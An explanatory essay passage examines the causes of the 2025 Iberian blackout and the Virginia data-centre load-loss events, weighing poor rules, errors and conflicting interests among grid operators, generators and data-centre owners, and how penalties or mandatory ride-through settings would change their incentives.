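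Red Eléctrica (2025) explained that its daily calculations always assumed that all the generators would meet their obligations. But according to Enlit, the panel found that gaps between expected and actual reactive power had occurred in Spain before. pv magazine reports that operators could not see the gap in real time, so they may not have known its size that morning.

The operator and the regulator each say the other should have acted. El Periódico's *Competencia reprocha a Red Eléctrica no haberle avisado antes del apagón* (2026) describes a hearing in the Spanish parliament on 18 May 2026. Red Eléctrica's president, Beatriz Corredor, said that the regulator was responsible for checking and punishing breaches, and that her company had been warning it since at least 2020 that procedure 7.4 was obsolete. Rocío Prieto, the regulator's energy director, replied that the regulator supervises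 after the event, that Red Eléctrica should have reported the breaches, and that the regulator would have opened proceedings if it had. She also said that in 2021 both Red Eléctrica and an association of large electricity companies had doubted whether renewable plants could control voltage continuously.

Owners of renewable plants have a different answer. Three industry associations, whose statement appears in pv Europe's *Insufficient voltage control decisive in Iberian blackout*, say that the law at the time did not allow renewables to take part in voltage control. The Electric Power Research Institute noted in a presentation that Spain had required the capability for many years but that nobody used it (EPRI, 2025). Both accounts can be true, because a plant could have had to install suitable inverters and then run them at a fixed power factor.

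### Conflicting interests, a poor rule or error

The blackout could be a case of owners saving money at the grid's expense, owners following a bad rule, or mistakes. The evidence differs by type of equipment.

The poor rule is by far the best explanation for the fixed power factor. The owners had no choice of setting, so they cannot have chosen a harmful one for profit. A company that owned every solar plant and the grid would presumably have wanted the plants to control voltage, as Portugal's did, but the Spanish owners were not blocking this, since their associations were asking for permission to do it.

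Even so, profit may have played a part in how fast the plants changed their output. Enlit reports the panel's warning about solar plants that cut production abruptly when prices turn negative. The owner is right to cut, since it would otherwise pay to produce unwanted power, but an abrupt cut causes a sudden change in voltage when the power factor is fixed. Suppose the price is −€5 per megawatt-hour and a 100-megawatt plant spreads its cut over ten minutes. It produces about 8 megawatt-hours more than if it stopped at once, which costs the owner about €42. An owner with no other reason to cut gradually would stop at once. This conflict of interest is real, but it would cost little to settle. The panel's warning is general and does not establish that prices caused the 500-megawatt fall on 28 April.

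Conflicting interests are most plausible among the conventional generators. A generator that consumes more reactive power heats its own equipment and wastes some energy, while the whole region benefits. Bialek lists the absence of penalties among the reasons generators did not comply.

A fine deters owners only if they expect it to cost them more than complying. Suppose meeting the target costs a gas plant €200 an hour and is worth €1,000 to everyone else. A single owner of the plant and the grid would meet it, but a separate owner saves €200 by ignoring it. If the authorities notice only one breach in 20, a €2,000 fine costs the owner an average of €100 for each hour of neglect, so ignoring the target still saves money. They would have to catch more than one breach in ten for the fine to work. In Spain, the regulator waited for reports from an operator that assumed everyone complied, so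 owners had little reason to expect a fine, whatever the law allowed.

This shows that owners could have saved money by neglecting the duty, but not that any of them neglected it for that reason. Power Magazine reports that in several cases the generators' settings appeared to follow the manufacturer's defaults instead of the full range that the grid rules called for. An owner who had calculated the savings might have left the defaults in place, but so would one who had never looked at them. At €200 an hour, or whatever the true figure is, many companies would not have thought the question worth an engineer's time.

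The early disconnections look more like error. A solar plant that disconnects when it doesn't need to also stops selling electricity, so its owner loses along with everyone else. A cautious owner might still prefer a low threshold to protect expensive inverters, which would conflict with everyone else's interests. But that motive doesn't explain a relay that measures in the wrong place. The Olive Press' *European report blames ‘lack of voltage control’ for causing Spain’s electricity blackout* (2026) reports that the panel could not explain some of the first losses because the plants' owners said they lacked the data.

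The Spanish regulator's investigation may settle some of this. González (2026), in *Spain's competition watchdog opens nearly 100 sanctioning proceedings over 2025 blackout*, reports that when the regulator announced the first proceedings, it said it had found signs of breaches that in some cases lasted a long time, and that opening a case did not mean blaming a company for the blackout. The number of proceedings had reached 66 by May 2026. Long-lasting breaches make a momentary fault on 28 April less likely, but the owner could have been saving money or could have forgotten the setting.

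By 3 December 2026 the regulator had worked out the first proposed fines, for minor breaches. The maximum is €600,000 each, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). In the invented example, a gas plant that ran for 3,000 hours and always ignored its target would save exactly this amount. Serious breaches carry fines of up to €6 million, according to Cándido's *Spain's competition regulator adds renewables sector to sanctioning proceedings for 2025 blackout*. Only three cases began in the most serious category. El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) lists Red Eléctrica's parent company, Redeia, and the electricity company Iberdrola among the companies facing them. In October the regulator expected to close about fifty cases in March 2027 and leave Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas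 de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026).

A fine establishes that a company broke a rule, but not that it profited from doing so. A simpler test would be to write to each owner whose settings are wrong and explain how to correct them, without threatening a penalty. Most owners who had made a mistake should then fix it, at least where the fix is cheap. Those who corrected the settings only after being penalised would probably have had an interest in leaving them alone.

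### Data centres that left the grid together

NERC's *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* describes an event in Virginia on 10 July 2024, when about 1,500 megawatts of data-centre demand dropped off the grid. The data centres' own controls had switched them to backup power, without any utility disconnecting them.

The trouble began when a lightning arrestor failed on a 230-kilovolt line. The line's protection cut the power and then switched it back on several times, because many faults clear by themselves. This one did not, so each attempt caused a new fault. Six faults occurred in 82 seconds, and each lowered the local voltage to between 25 and 40 percent of normal for at most 66 milliseconds.

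How a data centre returns to the grid after such a dip depends on the design of its backup system:

- A battery system takes over at once and normally hands the load back when the voltage recovers, so the grid loses the demand only briefly.
- A rotary system uses a flywheel to keep the power flowing while a diesel engine starts. Staff usually have to reconnect the load by hand.
- Some sites also count the dips. If they detect a certain number within a certain time, typically three within a minute, they move to backup power and stay there until someone reconnects them.

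The counting of dips caused most of the loss. When the third dip came, 16 seconds after the first, about 1,260 megawatts of load left the grid and did not return for hours. Frequency rose to 60.047 hertz and took about four minutes to settle. Voltage rose to 7 percent above normal because the lines were carrying less power, and operators brought it down by switching off capacitors.

Either side could have prevented this without much sacrifice. If the utility had tried to restore the line only once, there would have been two dips, too few to trigger a counter set to three. By NERC's timings, no 60-second period contained more than four dips, so a counter set to five would not have triggered either. The utility's engineers and the data centres' engineers had each chosen a reasonable setting, but the two settings worked badly together. This is a coordination problem as long as nobody objects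 to changing a setting.

The Northern Virginia event of 22 July 2026 was larger. PJM, which operates the grid across much of the eastern United States, discussed it with the local utility, Dominion, two weeks later. A mechanical failure had caused a fault, and although protection equipment cleared it correctly, data centres drawing 2,970 megawatts still disconnected from the grid. This raised the voltage, which caused another 1,099 megawatts of load to disconnect.

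The two waves add up to 4,069 megawatts, but PJM measured a fall in total demand of about 3,800, from 99,984 to 96,205. It ordered power stations to produce less and brought its area control error back within limits in nine minutes; the standard allows 30. It reported no significant harm to reliability, so nobody lost power because of the event. The reason for concern is the trend, since two earlier events in the same area, in July 2024 and February 2025, involved about 1,500 megawatts each.

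The second wave resembles the Spanish cascade on a smaller scale. In both places, equipment that protected itself raised the voltage for nearby equipment, which then did the same. In Virginia the nearby sites included other data centres, so part of the harm fell on the industry that caused it.

### Would a data centre choose to stay connected?

Ride-through means staying connected to the grid during a brief disturbance. The changes a data centre would need depend on its equipment. A site with batteries can already survive a dip of a few hundredths of a second, so it may only have to change how its counter works. A site with a rotary system might need new controls or a redesign before it could return to the grid automatically. Ride-through also carries a risk, because if the dips continue, the batteries may run down before the diesel engines take over, and both the computers and their cooling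 could stop.

Leaving the grid also costs money, because the site has to run on diesel. In this example, which uses invented figures, a 50-megawatt data centre that leaves spends three hours on backup power. Diesel power costs $300 more per megawatt-hour than grid power, so leaving costs the owner $45,000. It also does $15,000 of harm to the rest of the grid. A complete outage at the data centre would cost the owner $5 million, so the best choice depends on how much staying connected raises the chance of one.

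| Added chance of an outage | Expected cost of staying | Data-centre owner's choice | Choice of a single owner of the data centre and the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | $25,000 | Stay | Stay |
| 1 percent | $50,000 | Leave | Stay |
| 2 percent | $100,000 | Leave | Leave |

The interests conflict only when the added chance is between 0.9 and 1.2 percent. Below that range, leaving is worse for the owner too, and above it, leaving is better for the grid as a whole too. The range would be wider if a departure did more harm, but that harm is hard to estimate because it depends on what other sites do. One 50-megawatt site leaving by itself barely affects a grid that serves 100,000 megawatts of demand. The first wave in July 2026 was equivalent to about 60 such sites, although each owner's share made little difference.

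A data centre that stays connected gets only a small part of the benefit of ride-through. Power stations avoid a sudden order to cut production, other customers face less risk of damage or a blackout, and neighbouring data centres avoid a voltage spike that might force them off. If the grid did collapse, a data centre already running on its own diesel engines would be among the customers least affected, at least until its fuel ran low.

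So some owners would probably choose ride-through unprompted and others would not. A site with healthy batteries faces little risk from a single short dip, and its owner would save on diesel by staying connected. Emanuel Bernabeu, who chairs the PJM committee that reviewed the July event, thinks the data centres are too sensitive and disconnect too early. If he is right about the risk to their equipment, many of them belong in the top row of the table, and their owners have never reconsidered a cautious setting. NERC found that the suppliers of backup equipment determine much of how a site responds. A supplier has good reason to be cautious, because customers will blame it for an outage but not for a disturbance on the grid.

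Data-centre owners may see their risks differently from a grid operator, and they know more about their own equipment. Neither NERC nor PJM put a price on ride-through, so the size of any conflict is unknown. Engineers could learn more by offering to share test results and asking owners to set their equipment to disconnect after five dips instead of three. Owners who agreed would have had a coordination problem, while those who agreed only once someone paid them $15,000 for each disturbance they stayed connected through would have had a conflict of interest with the grid operator.

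### What a mandatory setting changes

North America's reliability standards have so far not required data centres to ride through changes in voltage or frequency. In May 2026, NERC issued an alert at its highest level about grid organisations' procedures for large computing loads, but the data centres themselves were not registered with NERC. On 16 July 2026, six days before the larger Virginia event, FERC ordered NERC to write the first enforceable standards for such loads and submit them by 31 December. PJM staff said this phase would not set minimum ride-through requirements, which they expected in 2027.

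On its own, a requirement to stay connected would not change the data centre owner's incentive to disconnect. In the middle row of the table, the owner would still save $5,000 by disconnecting. It might comply, seek an exemption or let the setting drift back after the inspection. A charge of $15,000 for each unnecessary disconnection would change the incentive, as Germany's new imbalance price did for traders. Staying connected would then cost the owner $50,000 and disconnecting would cost $60,000, so it would stay connected.

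Unlike the charge, a mandatory setting can keep a site connected when even a single owner of everything would want it to leave, as it would at an added risk of 2 percent. The rule therefore needs limits on how deep and how long a dip the equipment must withstand before it may disconnect. Whoever writes those limits needs to know the equipment well, whereas the charge leaves that judgement with the owner. But the charge works only if the owner responds to it before a disturbance, because no one can renegotiate a relay setting in 60 milliseconds, and the money cannot repair a grid that has collapsed.

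For owners in the top row, a requirement rules out settings they had no good reason to choose. Owners and their suppliers mainly learn from it which setting the grid needs. Grid operators have also tried to achieve this with voluntary guidelines. PJM and its members approved some for ride-through in 2019, when inverters on wind and solar plants were disconnecting during minor disturbances. A voluntary guideline should be enough where the old setting was an oversight, but it gives an owner who would lose by following it no reason to do so.

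Spain's regulator approved a new version of its voltage-control procedure, 7.4, in June 2025, and it came fully into force on 17 March 2026, according to Global Renewables Alliance's *Joint Statement* (2026). For renewable plants, the reform mostly adds permission to control voltage, and by May 2026 about 7,000 megawatts of renewable capacity had qualified to do so. For conventional generators, it adds penalties, which El Periódico reports apply to companies that fail to perform their voltage-control duties. The reform therefore changes the generators' obligations, and it also changes their incentives if the penalties exceed what they would save by not complying and someone checks that they comply.

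Spain already had mandatory limits for protection settings, but nobody had checked the relays against them, and some plants disconnected below the limits. The panel now wants grid operators to verify the settings and investigate every unexpected disconnection, even when nothing else goes wrong. One inspection may be enough if an owner set its relay too low by mistake, but an owner worried about its inverters would still prefer the lower threshold and would have to be checked again.
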